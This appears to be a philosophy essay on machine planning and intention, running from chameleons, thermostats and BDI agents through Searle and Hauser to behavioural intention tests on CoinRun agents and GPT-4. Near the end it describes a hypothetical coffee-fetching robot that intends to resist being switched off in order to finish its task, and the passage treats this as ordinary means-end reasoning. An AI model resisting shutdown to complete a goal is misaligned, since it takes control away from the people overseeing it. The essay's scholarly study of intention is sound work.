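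A chameleon catching a fly looks as though it wants the fly. If we found that one fairly simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, Bennett expected most thoughtful people to say "Oh, so that's all it was!" Such a chameleon differs from an animal that hunts rabbits by running, digging and keeping still in response to various sights, smells and sounds. The only thing these inputs have in common is that each is evidence that some movement would get the animal a rabbit, and the only thing its movements have in common is that each is likely to get one. Somebody who knows what the animal is after can predict that it will go for the next rabbit without knowing which muscles it will use.

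Donald Davidson took this to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that it matters whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows about it. This seems better than the position of Searle, who thought we would stop ascribing beliefs to a robot once we learned that it ran a program. On Bennett's view, we would have to look at what the program did. Counting mechanisms can be difficult, though, because, as he allowed, two of them might share most of their parts. He also treated the distinction as a matter of degree.

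The unity condition is not sufficient. Bennett imagined a man who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. They happen to be the only cities he knows that have a particular system of local government. This is a coincidence, so it wouldn't help us predict how he would feel about the next such city. An animal might also have its various rabbit-catching mechanisms by coincidence, and then its wanting rabbits would explain nothing. There has to be a reason why it has many mechanisms that all lead to rabbits. Evolution or the ability to learn from experience can provide that reason.

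For Bennett, a designer's purposes can make it more reasonable to explain what a device does by its goals. If the designer put the mechanisms in because they all served the same goal, we are entitled to expect further mechanisms that serve it. Critics of machine intentionality usually treat a designer's purposes as a reason to think that the device's goals aren't its own. Bennett's argument doesn't show that the goals belong to the device in Searle's sense, but it does show that they can explain what the device does even if they came from someone else.

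Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes a related test for states that shape what a system does. She argues that such a state is a representation only if it could bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's brain that leads it to grasp things can produce the grasp with different fingers and from different starting positions, so it is useful to say that the state represents grasping. A nerve cell in the spine that makes a muscle contract can do so in only one way, so she classes it as a mere trigger. The bee dance passes the test because it gets bees to the nectar even when the wind changes how they have to fly. James Watt's governor, which used the angle of two spinning arms to control the valve of a steam engine, fails because the arms can open the valve in only one way.

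Ward also requires the state's contribution to be specific, meaning roughly that small changes to the state make small changes to the outcome. A set point meets this requirement, since turning the dial up one degree makes the room about one degree warmer. The fuse in the heater's plug is just as necessary for a warm room, but it does not determine how warm the room gets.

An ordinary thermostat still seems to fail the test as a whole, because it can only switch a heater on and off. One could object that heating for five minutes and heating for ten are different behaviours. Ward recognises that if we divide behaviour this finely, even a heart would pass, because it can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. She suggests that we might count only the differences that matter for the explanation we want, or only those that matter to the part of the system that uses the state. Neither suggestion settles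 every case, but heating for five minutes and heating for ten would hardly count as different under the first.

Bennett and Ward would disagree about some devices. A fire alarm that responds to smoke, heat and the flicker of flames, but only ever rings a bell, has the varied inputs that Bennett was looking for and lacks the varied outputs that Ward requires. A house with one thermometer, a radiator, a cooling unit and motorised blinds has varied outputs but only one kind of input. Its set point of 20°C can bring about that temperature by heating, cooling or shading, so it has a good claim to represent that temperature on Ward's account. With more kinds of sensor, it might do well on Bennett's account too. Yet the house could do all this by following a fixed table of which machine to run in which conditions, without ever comparing ways of reaching 20°C.

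## What a device needs in order to select among plans

To select among plans, a machine needs states that stand for actions it has not taken, and it must adopt one of those actions because of how that action compares with the others. Being able to tell sensing from acting is not enough for this. It isn't strictly necessary either, because a machine can compare courses of action without any sensors or motors.

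### Three loops and a chess program

A thermostat senses and acts, but it doesn't select among plans, and adding more control loops of the same kind doesn't change that. A greenhouse might have three separate controllers, one that turns on a heater when the air is too cold, another that opens a vent when it is too damp, and a third that switches on lamps when it gets dark. On a dull, wet afternoon, all three run at once. The open vent lets in cold air, so the heater works harder, and no part of the system detects that these two loops are working against each other.

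An engineer could add a rule that keeps the vent shut whenever the heater is on. The greenhouse would then do one thing instead of another, but it would follow the rule whether this saved a little electricity or killed every plant. Ferreira points out in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) that feedback explains how a system moves towards an active target, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter.

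A chess program can select among plans without sensors or actuators. Given a position, it tries out sequences of moves, works out where each would leave the pieces, scores the results and picks the best sequence. It needs no camera to look at a board and no arm to move the pieces. A keyboard might count as a sensor and a screen as an actuator, but the program doesn't need those either. The manufacturer could store a position in its memory at the factory, and it would still compare sequences of moves even if nobody ever looked at the answer.

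The program has both informational states and goal states. One part of its memory represents where the pieces are, and another represents the result it is working towards. As with the thermostat, the two kinds of state are distinguished by the jobs they do, not by the hardware that contains them. A motor, for example, may contain an informational state, such as a counter that records how long it has been running. But having both kinds of state is not enough for selecting among plans, since an electronic thermostat has both and does not compare plans.

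### A room to warm by six o'clock

Consider a controller with a real choice of methods. At 15:00 a room is at 17°C, and its owner wants it to reach 20°C by 18:00. Missing the deadline costs 100, in whatever units the owner likes. There are three options:

- an electric heater, which takes one hour and costs 90;
- a heat pump, which takes two hours and costs 40;
- opening the blinds, which takes three hours and is free, but has only a 0.5 chance of working because it depends on the sun.

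The expected cost of each option is its running cost plus the cost of being late, weighted by the chance of being late:

expected cost = running cost + 100 × P(late).

For the blinds this is 0 + 100 × 0.5 = 50. The heater and the pump will certainly be on time, so they cost 90 and 40, and the pump wins. The answer changes if the forecast improves or the deadline moves:

| Situation | Heater | Heat pump | Blinds | Best option |
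|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline 18:00, chance of sun 0.5 | 90 | 40 | 50 | Heat pump |
| Deadline 18:00, chance of sun 0.9 | 90 | 40 | 10 | Blinds |
| Deadline 16:00, chance of sun 0.5 | 90 | 140 | 100 | Heater |

With the earlier deadline, the owner would pay 40 to run the pump and another 100 because it finished late. The blinds could not warm the room in time even in bright sunshine.

In all three situations the room is 3°C below the set point. A device that responds only to that difference will do the same thing in each, so it will be wrong in at least two.

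### Six requirements

To get these answers by comparing the options, a controller needs:

1. information that it can use for more than one purpose;
2. a goal that it stores apart from any particular response;
3. a model of what its actions would lead to;
4. a way of generating alternatives;
5. a way of comparing them;
6. a means of holding to the one it adopts.

In *Thought in a Hostile World*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny described how animals might have come to meet the first of these. Spurrett, in *The Natural History of Desire*, explains that Sterelny began with "detection systems", which link one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when hair cells on its head register a gust of air. Such a system needs few resources, but other animals can exploit it. Some fireflies approach a pattern of flashes to find a mate, and predators produce the same pattern to catch them.

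An animal can improve on this by combining several cues. Reed warblers decide whether to throw an egg out of the nest based on its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby. An animal can also have several responses to the same thing, such as fleeing from a predator, approaching it, or staying put to watch it. Sterelny credited animals that have both abilities with "decoupled representations". These track something in the world but, unlike pushmi-pullyu representations such as the hen's food call, do not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour.

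The heating controller needs its forecast to be decoupled in this way. If a light sensor were wired only to the blinds, bright weather could open them but could not count against running the pump. In the second situation, the controller rejects the pump because of the sun, even though the sun doesn't affect how well the pump works.

Sterelny was less convinced that animals needed to represent their goals. He thought that drives such as thirst could control much of what they do, with a fixed ranking to settle conflicts between drives. Unlike a predator, which may gain by deceiving its prey, the parts of one body have nothing to gain by deceiving each other, so an animal's internal signals should be fairly trustworthy. Spurrett replies that simple responses to these signals might not be good enough even if the signals were perfectly clear. The heating example supports Spurrett, because the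 controller's signal that the room is 3°C too cold is perfectly clear but doesn't settle which machine to use.

A controller without a separate goal might store only the instruction to run the pump at 15:00, which is like a habit. Sterelny contrasted creatures of habit with "intentional" agents, which are sensitive to what an action is worth and what it leads to. The habitual controller would run the pump even if the owner had gone away and no longer minded a cold room, or if the blinds had already warmed the room. A controller that stores "20°C by 18:00" can pursue that goal by any of the three methods and can stop when the room reaches 20°C.

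The controller also needs a model of what its actions lead to, because a goal alone gives it no reason to prefer any of its three switches. In Jonathan Bennett's example, a thermostat whose boiler has been disconnected keeps closing its switch to no effect, which shows that it has no such model. The heating controller stores figures for how long each method takes and what it costs, but these can be wrong. If a clogged filter means the pump now takes four hours, a controller with the old figure will choose the pump and miss the deadline.

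To use the model, the controller has to represent situations that don't exist. At 15:00, for example, it needs a state that represents the room at 20°C an hour later with the heater on. If it treated this state as a reading, it would stop, because the job would seem to be done. If it treated the state as a goal, it would turn on the heater before it had evaluated the pump. Aaron Sloman calls such a state "imagination-like". It has content, as belief-like and desire-like states do, but for the moment it doesn't have to match the room and doesn't cause the device to change the room to match it. A "plan-like" state represents steps towards a goal and can guide the device through them once the device adopts the plan. Like Sloman's other labels, these describe only the roles that states play.

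The controller also needs a way to produce alternatives, because it can't select a plan it doesn't have, however accurately it calculates the costs of the others. Somebody could give it a list of three, but a controller that can combine steps might do better. It could open the blinds at 15:00, check them at 16:00, and start the pump then if the sun has not come out. If it is clear by 16:00 whether the sun will be enough, this plan has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 40 = 20, half the cost of simply running the pump.

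Generating every possible plan is rarely practical. Ten possible actions at each of eight steps give 100 million sequences. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that a realistic agent cannot aim to find the best possible plan. It also argues that agents should evaluate plans by their expected values but cannot simply compare plans by those values. One difficulty is that plans differ in size. Running the pump costs less than running it and charging the car, but the second plan does more. The heating example avoids this difficulty because all three options serve one goal over the same afternoon.

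A controller can compare plans without using expected costs. It might pick the cheapest option that is certain to be on time. In the second situation it would then run the pump, which its owner might find too cautious, but it would still have compared the options. A controller that couldn't compare options and took the first one on its list that would work would run the expensive heater whenever the heater was listed first.

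Finally, suppose the controller starts at 14:00 and the chance of sun hovers around 0.6, where the blinds and the pump have the same expected cost. If the controller recalculates every minute and acts on each result at once, it may keep opening the blinds, closing them and restarting the pump. If this continues until 17:00, only the heater can still meet the deadline, and the owner will have to pay 90. The controller needs a way to stick to a plan when the case for changing it is weak.

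Commitment is a less general requirement than the other five. A chess program can search from scratch at every move because the pieces stay where they are while it searches. A device that could recalculate instantly and switch plans without any loss would have little need for commitment, although it would still need something to turn the result of its comparison into action.

Having parts that meet each requirement also isn't enough. Ferreira objects to treating agency as a sum of components, since a system may have a model, a memory, goals and a planner and still fail to organise what it does around an aim. A controller could compare the costs of its plans correctly and display them on a screen, while a clock turned on the heater at 17:00 every day regardless of the result.

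### A lookup table with the same outputs

An engineer could do the calculations in advance and store only the answers in a table. For example, the entry for a deadline of 18:00 and a 0.5 chance of sun would be "heat pump", and the entry for a 0.9 chance would be "blinds". A controller that looked up these entries would do exactly what the comparing controller does in the same situations, but it would not compare the options itself, because the engineer did that when she wrote the table.

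If a device calculated the table itself last night and is using it today, it selected its plan last night. People do the same when they work out the best way to get to the office and then take that route every morning without thinking about it.

Behaviour can help to distinguish the two controllers. Suppose the owner announces that missing the deadline now costs only 30. The expected cost of the blinds falls to 15, so the comparing controller opens them. The other controller, whose table lists only deadlines and forecasts, still runs the pump. But opening the blinds doesn't prove that a device has compared anything, because somebody might have given it a larger table, and for any finite set of tests there is a table that would pass.

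Such a table would need about 240 billion entries to cover 24 deadlines, 101 chances of sun, and 100 possible values each for the three running costs and the penalty. If a small device does well across that whole range, this is strong evidence that it isn't using such a table. Poor behaviour is weaker evidence that a device doesn't select among plans, because a controller that compares plans using bad figures may do worse than a well-made table.

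It is usually better to look inside the device. The comparing controller stores 40 as the cost of the pump. If an engineer changes only this number, to 60, the controller will open the blinds, which cost 50. A table that contains only the final answers has no such number to change. This intervention tests whether the controller adopts an option *because* of how it compares, and researchers use similar methods to look for planning inside language models.

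### Plans that limit deliberation

Michael Bratman's account of intention offers a reason for a device to stick to its plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) noted in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that reasoning takes time, and the world may change before it is finished. An agent that tried to work out the best action at every moment might keep getting answers that were out of date. They proposed that one of the main purposes of a plan is to limit how much more the agent has to reason.

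Suppose a woman plans to attend a meeting. She now has to work out how to get there. She can ignore any option that would make her miss it, and when she plans the rest of her day, she can usually assume she will be there. She doesn't have to keep asking whether the meeting is the best use of her afternoon.

These plans are usually partial. She might plan to buy a book without deciding whether to pay in cash or by card. Spending all her cash at lunch would conflict with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan merely to buy it. Leaving the details until later lets her consider what she learns in the meantime, but she must fill them in before it is too late to carry out the plan.

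The heating controller can use a partial plan in the same way. At 15:00 it may decide to run the pump without settling when to start, as long as it starts by 16:00. Whatever time it picks, the pump will be running between 16:00 and 17:00. If the wiring can't carry the pump and the car charger together, the controller can rule out charging the car during that hour without calculating how much money it would save.

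Bratman and colleagues divided this work between several processes. A "means-end reasoner" generates ways of filling in existing plans, and an "opportunity analyser" generates options when the surroundings change. A "compatibility filter" then removes options that conflict with what the agent already intends, and deliberation weighs the rest. The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation.

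Sometimes an option that is incompatible with the agent's current plan is still good enough to consider. A "filter override" checks for signs of this, and if it finds them, the agent deliberates about whether to keep its plan or adopt the new option.

### Choice with commitment

If plans limit later reasoning, the designer has to settle when a device may drop one. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out conditions for this in a formal logic. Their basic notion is a "persistent goal". According to Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it meets three conditions:

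- it chooses that *p* be true later;
- it believes that *p* is not true now;
- it will not give up this choice before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be.

The last condition supplies the commitment. An intention to do something is a persistent goal to have done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The requirement about belief is meant to rule out doing the thing by accident.

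Let *p* be "the room is at 20°C". If the sun unexpectedly warms the room, the controller can drop its persistent goal, because it now has a reading of 20°C. But the sun's warming the room does not carry out an intention to warm it with the pump, any more than the draught carried out the woman's intention to shut the door. The theory is also meant to separate what an agent intends from the side effects it expects. The controller's model may predict that the pump will hum, but if the pump runs silently, the controller has no reason to look for another way of making a noise.

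These conditions alone make agents rather fanatical. A controller that could drop its goal only when the room was warm or could never become warm would keep heating the room after the owner had moved out. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allowed an agent's commitment to depend on its other beliefs and goals, such as the belief that somebody lives there.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh found more technical problems, which Creel and colleagues tried to repair. One was that an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because after the first time it would already have achieved what it was supposed to be committed to. Creel and colleagues replied that people intend actions for their results. A lumberjack's second blow is meant to make a deeper cut than the first. Similarly, if the controller runs the pump for two separate hours, the first might be meant to get the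 room to 18.5°C and the second to get it to 20°C.

Singh also objected that, under the original definition, an agent could not pursue two intentions at once unless it knew in advance how to fit all their steps together. This would rule out the partial plans that Bratman thought useful. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguished a weak intention, a commitment that may lack a complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent also believes that what it is about to do will succeed.

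Creel and colleagues' answer to a third problem is less satisfying. In the original theory, some persistent goals were bound to come true even if the agent did nothing about them. To fix this, they added the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever. This gives the right result, but a designer would still have to build a device that satisfies the assumption.

### The belief-desire-intention architecture

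Michael Georgeff and his colleagues had already been building such devices. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) described a mobile robot that explicitly represented its "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" and could start acting on a plan before working out all the details. This approach became known as the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture.

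Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, used air traffic control to explain why a system might need beliefs, desires and intentions. It needs beliefs because it can't observe everything at once. Aircraft report the wind only at particular places and times, so the system must store those reports and update them. It needs desires because it must record its objectives, which may conflict, such as landing two aircraft at particular times while using the runway as fully as possible.

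A device needs intentions because the world may change while it is choosing a plan or carrying one out. Under classical decision theory, it would choose again after every change, which could take too long. An ordinary computer program would carry on to the end regardless, which might be disastrous. Rao and Georgeff therefore had the system store its latest choice as an intention, so that it could keep to that choice without making it again.

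Their system repeats a cycle of seven steps, which the heating controller could follow like this:

1. It reads a queue of recent events and generates options. The room is at 17°C and must be at 20°C by 18:00, so the options are the heater, the pump and the blinds.
2. It deliberates and selects the pump.
3. It adds running the pump to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a simple action now, it performs the action. In this case it starts the pump.
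5. It collects new events, such as a changed forecast or a fault in the pump.
6. It drops desires and intentions that it has already satisfied.
7. It drops those that it can no longer satisfy.

Suppose the pump breaks down at 15:30. The controller drops its intention to use the pump but keeps its goal of warming the room, because the heater could still do that. The blinds would now take until 18:30, which gives them an expected cost of 100, so on the next cycle the controller selects the heater, which has an expected cost of 90.

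*An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* describes a simpler loop in which an agent observes the world, updates its model, deliberates, makes a plan and executes it before starting again. A controller running that loop would not detect the breakdown until it had finished trying to carry out its plan.

Rao and Georgeff also described three policies for dropping commitments. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, so the controller would keep trying to run the broken pump. A "single-minded" agent drops a commitment when a change in its beliefs warrants it, so it would give up on the broken pump. It would keep its commitment, though, if the pump was working and the owner stopped caring about the temperature. An "open-minded" agent could stop in either case because it also responds to changes in its desires.

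They thought the right policy depended on the purpose. Their air traffic system, OASIS, which was on trial at Sydney airport, used a single-minded agent to decide the order in which aircraft should land. The agent kept to an order until it believed all the aircraft had landed or the next one could not land on time. If the wind changed but all the aircraft could still land on time, the agent did not recalculate, even though another order might have been slightly better.

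The seven-step cycle was an idealisation. Some of the reasoning it called for was impossible to compute, so working systems used simpler beliefs and a library of plans that people had written. Each plan specified the event that triggered it, the conditions in which it could be used, and a series of actions or smaller goals. If the library had only one plan for each event, the system would go through all seven steps without comparing any plans.

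OASIS was more sophisticated than the lookup table, but people had still done some of the selecting before it ran. An aircraft could arrive at the right time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed, but the library gave the aircraft agents only the routes that used the least fuel. Calling part of a program "intentions" also doesn't settle whether the system intends or chooses anything.

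### When reconsidering pays

Bratman and colleagues used a robot called Rosie, which repairs computer equipment, to illustrate why reconsidering a plan is not always worthwhile. Rosie plans to fix a video display by replacing the picture tube, but on arrival discovers that somebody has turned the contrast down. Turning it up is so much cheaper than fitting a new tube that the plan is clearly worth reconsidering. But suppose the old tube is faulty and Rosie could repair it. Comparing repair with replacement is complicated, and if repair turns out to be only slightly better, Rosie would have done better to fit the new tube and go on to the next job.

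Ideally, Rosie would reconsider only when doing so would lead to a change worth the time spent deliberating. Bratman and colleagues pointed out that no filter could guarantee this, and that any filter that did would make deliberation redundant. If reconsidering always led to adopting the new option, Rosie might as well adopt it immediately. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, also concludes that the filter override must be an imperfect predictor of what deliberation would decide, but one that takes little computation.

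Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested an agent with such a filter in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which the agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to decide whether to carry on towards its present hole or go for another. In one version it deliberated by calculating

value = score ÷ (distance to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles needed).

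The filter override used a simpler test, which reopened deliberation if the new hole was worth more than the old one by at least some margin.

Suppose the agent is one step from a hole worth 6 points, and the tile it needs is one step from the hole. The value is 6 ÷ (1 + 2) = 2. A hole worth 12 points then appears four steps away, with the nearest tile three steps from it, so its value is 12 ÷ (4 + 6) = 1.2. If the margin is 5 points, the agent wastes time reconsidering, only to stick with the first hole. A margin of 10 would prevent this, but the agent would then also ignore a 12-point hole right beside it.

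How often an agent should reconsider depends on how quickly its surroundings change. David Kinny and Georgeff used a version of Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered at every clock tick, after a fixed number of ticks, or only when they finished their current task. Cariani calls agents of the last kind "stubborn" and reports that they did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating. When it changed very fast, the agents that reconsidered at every tick did best.

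Cariani thinks a good policy for reconsidering plans should depend on what has changed, not just on how much time has passed. Comparing points is too specific to Tileworld, and comparing the overall desirability of two options could take as much work as deliberation. He therefore proposes that an agent reconsider whenever an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation. The heating controller might reconsider if the price of running the heater fell from 90 to 10, since it could check this without working out the expected cost of every plan.

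This seems a sensible compromise, but it can miss options that are moderately better in several respects but outstanding in none. A new heating method that cost 30 instead of 40, worked a little faster and made slightly less noise might never trigger reconsideration, even if the owner would clearly prefer it.

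## Whether a machine that selects a plan acts with intention

Suppose the heating controller meets all six requirements, selects the pump at 15:00, and stores that choice until it starts the pump at 15:30. Rao and Georgeff would have called the stored choice an intention. But someone could agree that the controller selects a plan and still deny that it intends or chose to run the pump.

### Raising an arm

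Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if you subtract the fact that your arm went up from the fact that you raised it. Searle's answer was an intention. In *Minds Brains and Science*, Searle (1986) divides an action into a mental part and a physical part. When a man pushes a car, the mental part is his intention to move it, which comes with an experience of effort, and the physical part is the movement of his body and the car. If the car doesn't budge, he has still tried to move it.

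Two experiments show that a bodily movement and the intention to make it can occur without each other. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the motor cortex of his patients, and their limbs moved without their intending it. The patients typically told him that he had done it and they hadn't. In a much older experiment, which Searle credits to William James, someone anaesthetises a man's arm, holds it at his side in a dark room, and orders him to raise it. The man intends to raise it and thinks he has, and is surprised to learn that it didn't go up.

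The intention must cause what it represents, as in the case of the woman and her door. Searle called this "intentional causation". A billiard ball that hits another makes the second ball roll but does not represent its rolling.

A person's intention also determines what they are doing. A man walking to Hyde Park may also be getting closer to Patagonia, wearing out his shoes and pushing air molecules about. But he is only trying to walk to Hyde Park, and he can report this without observing himself because he knows what he intends.

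Some intentions don't come from a plan. People in conversation rarely work out what to say next, but they still say it intentionally. Searle therefore distinguished a "prior intention", formed before acting, from an "intention in action", present while acting. McDowell (2011) illustrates how the two are connected with a woman on a kerb who intends to cross when the light turns green. On Searle's account, when she sees it change, her prior intention starts to produce intentions in action, which move her legs.

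The heating controller has much the same structure. Its stored choice represents the pump running and, at 15:30, produces a signal that makes the pump run. If an electrician starts the pump by touching two wires together, the pump runs but the controller didn't start it, as with Penfield's patients. If the switch sticks, the controller sends its signal but the pump doesn't start, as with James's patient.

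Searle would have called this resemblance superficial, because he thought nothing in the controller was mental. But his theory of action doesn't show that nothing in it is mental. The theory describes how an intention must be related to a movement, and the stored choice is related to the pump in that way if it represents the pump's running at all. Searle's case against machine intentions depends on his claim that a program's states represent nothing except to people who interpret them, and his theory of action does little to support that claim.

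He added that nobody has just one intention and no other mental states. To intend to drive from London to Oxford, a person must believe that he has a car and that Oxford is close enough. He must also be able to drive, which is a skill rather than a belief. Besides its stored choice, the controller has only a forecast, a deadline and a few running times and costs. This might be a reason to say that it has a very limited intention, but less clearly a reason to say that it has none.

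### Hauser's dilemma

Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, turned the example of the arm against Searle. A technician might lift a robot's arm to check its alignment, just as a doctor might lift a patient's. A short circuit might make the robot's arm jerk upwards, as a seizure might make the patient's. In none of these cases does the owner of the arm raise it. If we distinguish between a robot's raising its arm and the arm's merely going up, much as we do with people, then Searle has two options:

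- An intention makes the difference for robots too, in which case robots have intentions.
- Something else makes the difference for robots, in which case action is not simply movement plus an intention.

Hauser concluded that robots act on either option.

Searle could easily accept the second option. He could say that a robot "raises its arm" whenever its own control system moves the arm, and that this has nothing to do with intention. Hauser's own example of the wind supports this reply. If you subtract the tree's being uprooted from the wind's uprooting it, a causal process is left over, but not an intention. So the dilemma shows only that robots act in some sense, perhaps only as the wind does.

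Hauser therefore needed to show that robots do things on purpose, and he argued from side effects. Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on a light, and the light alerts a prowler she doesn't know about. She turns on the light on purpose but doesn't alert the prowler on purpose, even though she does both with the same movement. Hauser argued that the same distinction applies to a robot programmed to turn on the light. On Searle's view the robot intends neither, so there is no such distinction between its turning on the light and its alerting the prowler.

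Philosophers often express this by saying that people act under some descriptions and not others. Searle preferred the word "aspects" because he thought animals without language act this way too. A dog might fetch a ball and tear up a flower bed in a single run, but it is only trying to fetch the ball.

Hauser thought that his own computer acted under aspects. His printer stood to the east of the computer, so initialising the printer involved sending electric signals east. But the program was for initialising the printer, not for sending current east, and the computer would still have initialised the printer if he had moved it to the west. He added that which program a computer is running depends on facts about the computer, such as which diskette is in the drive, so the difference between initialising the printer and sending current east is not just a matter of how someone describes what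 the computer does.

The printer isn't a very convincing example. Moving it changes nothing inside the computer, which keeps sending the same signals down the same cable. A doorbell would also pass this test, since its button rings the bell wherever the bell hangs. A better example would be a device that changes its behaviour to get the same result. If the pump breaks down, the heating controller turns on the heater, so "warming the room" describes what it is doing better than "running the pump".

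### Whether everything would act

Searle warned that if as-if intentionality were real, everything would be mental. His warning applies to actions too, since water would then literally try to get to the bottom of the hill. Hauser replied that some talk of a computer's actions is obviously more figurative than the rest. People naturally say that the operating system recognised a print command, but someone who says "it erased my files because it hates me" is joking or complaining. The computer behaves very much as if it recognises commands and only slightly as if it hates anyone. We already use differences in behaviour to decide which mental states to ascribe to people and animals, and Hauser thought that these differences would also stop us from ascribing minds to everything.

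This is a good answer to the claim that there is nowhere to stop. It doesn't show that the less figurative remarks are literally true, since a very good imitation of recognising a command might still be an imitation. But Hauser thought the burden of proof was on Searle, who had himself written elsewhere that anyone who says a sentence is ambiguous needs to show it. Searle's view implies that adding machines don't really add and that the chess computer Deep Thought didn't really play chess, so he needed some evidence that "add" and "play" have a second, figurative sense when applied to machines.

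Hauser distinguished between merely causing something, doing it on purpose, and doing it with the kind of deliberation that law and morality require for full responsibility. Children and animals often do things on purpose without such deliberation, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. Hauser put robots in the same category, and did not claim that they are responsible for what they do.

### Gunderson's reply

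The philosopher Keith Gunderson (1994) agreed with Hauser that such robots really act, and act under aspects, but in *Movements, Actions, the Internal, & Hauser Robots* he denied that this was evidence of a mind. Because we are intuitively convinced that these machines aren't conscious, he thought they show that detecting and calculating can occur without the mental states we normally associate with them. He called this the "dementalizability" of acts.

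The three philosophers were disagreeing about which of these claims to give up, since they can't all be true:

1. Anything that acts on purpose has mental states.
2. Some robots act on purpose.
3. No robot has mental states.

Searle denied that robots act on purpose, Hauser held that they have mental states, and Gunderson denied that acting on purpose requires mental states.

Gunderson's position is quite plausible for calculating. A pocket calculator gets the right answer by a reliable method, but few people conclude that it has beliefs about numbers. The position seems harder to extend to intending. If the heating controller adopts the pump in order to warm the room, it seems contradictory to say that it acts on purpose but intends nothing. Gunderson might say that the controller's purpose is not a mental state, but the disagreement would then be about what counts as mental.

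Hauser (1994), in *Propositional Actitudes*, replied that what the robots do gives us a reason to ascribe mental states to them, at least until someone provides a better reason not to. He thought appeals to consciousness were too weak to provide one, because the evidence about which things are conscious is so disputed and theories connect consciousness so poorly with the rest of the mind. A better theory of consciousness might still vindicate Gunderson.

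### A definition of intended effects

The heating controller's model may predict both that the room will get warm and that the pump will hum. To say which it intends, we need a definition of intention that a machine could meet. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

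For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them. She therefore intends them to grow.

In another example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if her car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect. This test captures what lawyers call direct intent but leaves out indirect intent, which also covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when someone blows up a plane for the insurance.

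The formal version compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes. The main condition is that, for some π′,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* fixed as π would have made it.

No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy this condition. Without that restriction, Bob would count as intending to destroy the car, because the fire would also be pointless if both the money and the car's destruction were guaranteed without it.

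The heating controller runs the pump because doing so has a penalty of 40, while opening the blinds has an expected penalty of 50. If opening the blinds were certain to warm the room by 18:00, its penalty would be zero and the controller would choose it instead. The controller therefore intends the room to be warm by then. If opening the blinds were certain to produce a hum, its penalty would still be 50 and the controller would still run the pump, so it does not intend the hum.

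People sometimes act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice might give to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and she might keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Under the definition, she intends all three benefits, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also starts to arrive.

This account also counts the means to a goal as intended. Ward and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. To do so, it must get the beans, operate the espresso machine, and resist any attempt to switch it off before it has finished. It intends each of these steps, because it could leave out any step whose result was certain to happen anyway. It intends to stay on only because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise, so it need not fear being switched off or care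 about its own survival.

The agent's beliefs also matter. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and gets so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wants his uncle dead and causes his death, but he doesn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he doesn't know the pedestrian is his uncle. The definition therefore uses the agent's own model of what causes what. An agent can intend an outcome only if, according to that model, its decision helps to cause it.

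Searle could accept nearly all of this as an account of *which* effects an agent intends. But it assumes that the agent has a model of the world and prefers some outcomes to others, and he denied that machines have beliefs or desires. We can use the definition to work out what the controller intends if it has intentions, but not to establish whether it has any.

### Testing for intention

It is hard to look inside a modern AI system and find its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Under this definition, a system intends an outcome if it would change what it does when that outcome was guaranteed. They proved that the two definitions agree for an agent that always chooses the best available policy, however the tester changes its surroundings, and that switches from its usual policy only when that policy is no longer the best.

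They applied this test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies. One program, which other researchers had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, continued to the end of the level even when a coin was put directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not what it intended, or at least was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A second program, trained with coins in many different places, changed course to collect them. On the original levels, both programs would have run to the right and picked up the coin, so only the intervention revealed the difference between them.

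Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

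In another test, GPT-4 was given the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and changed its approach once the user had.

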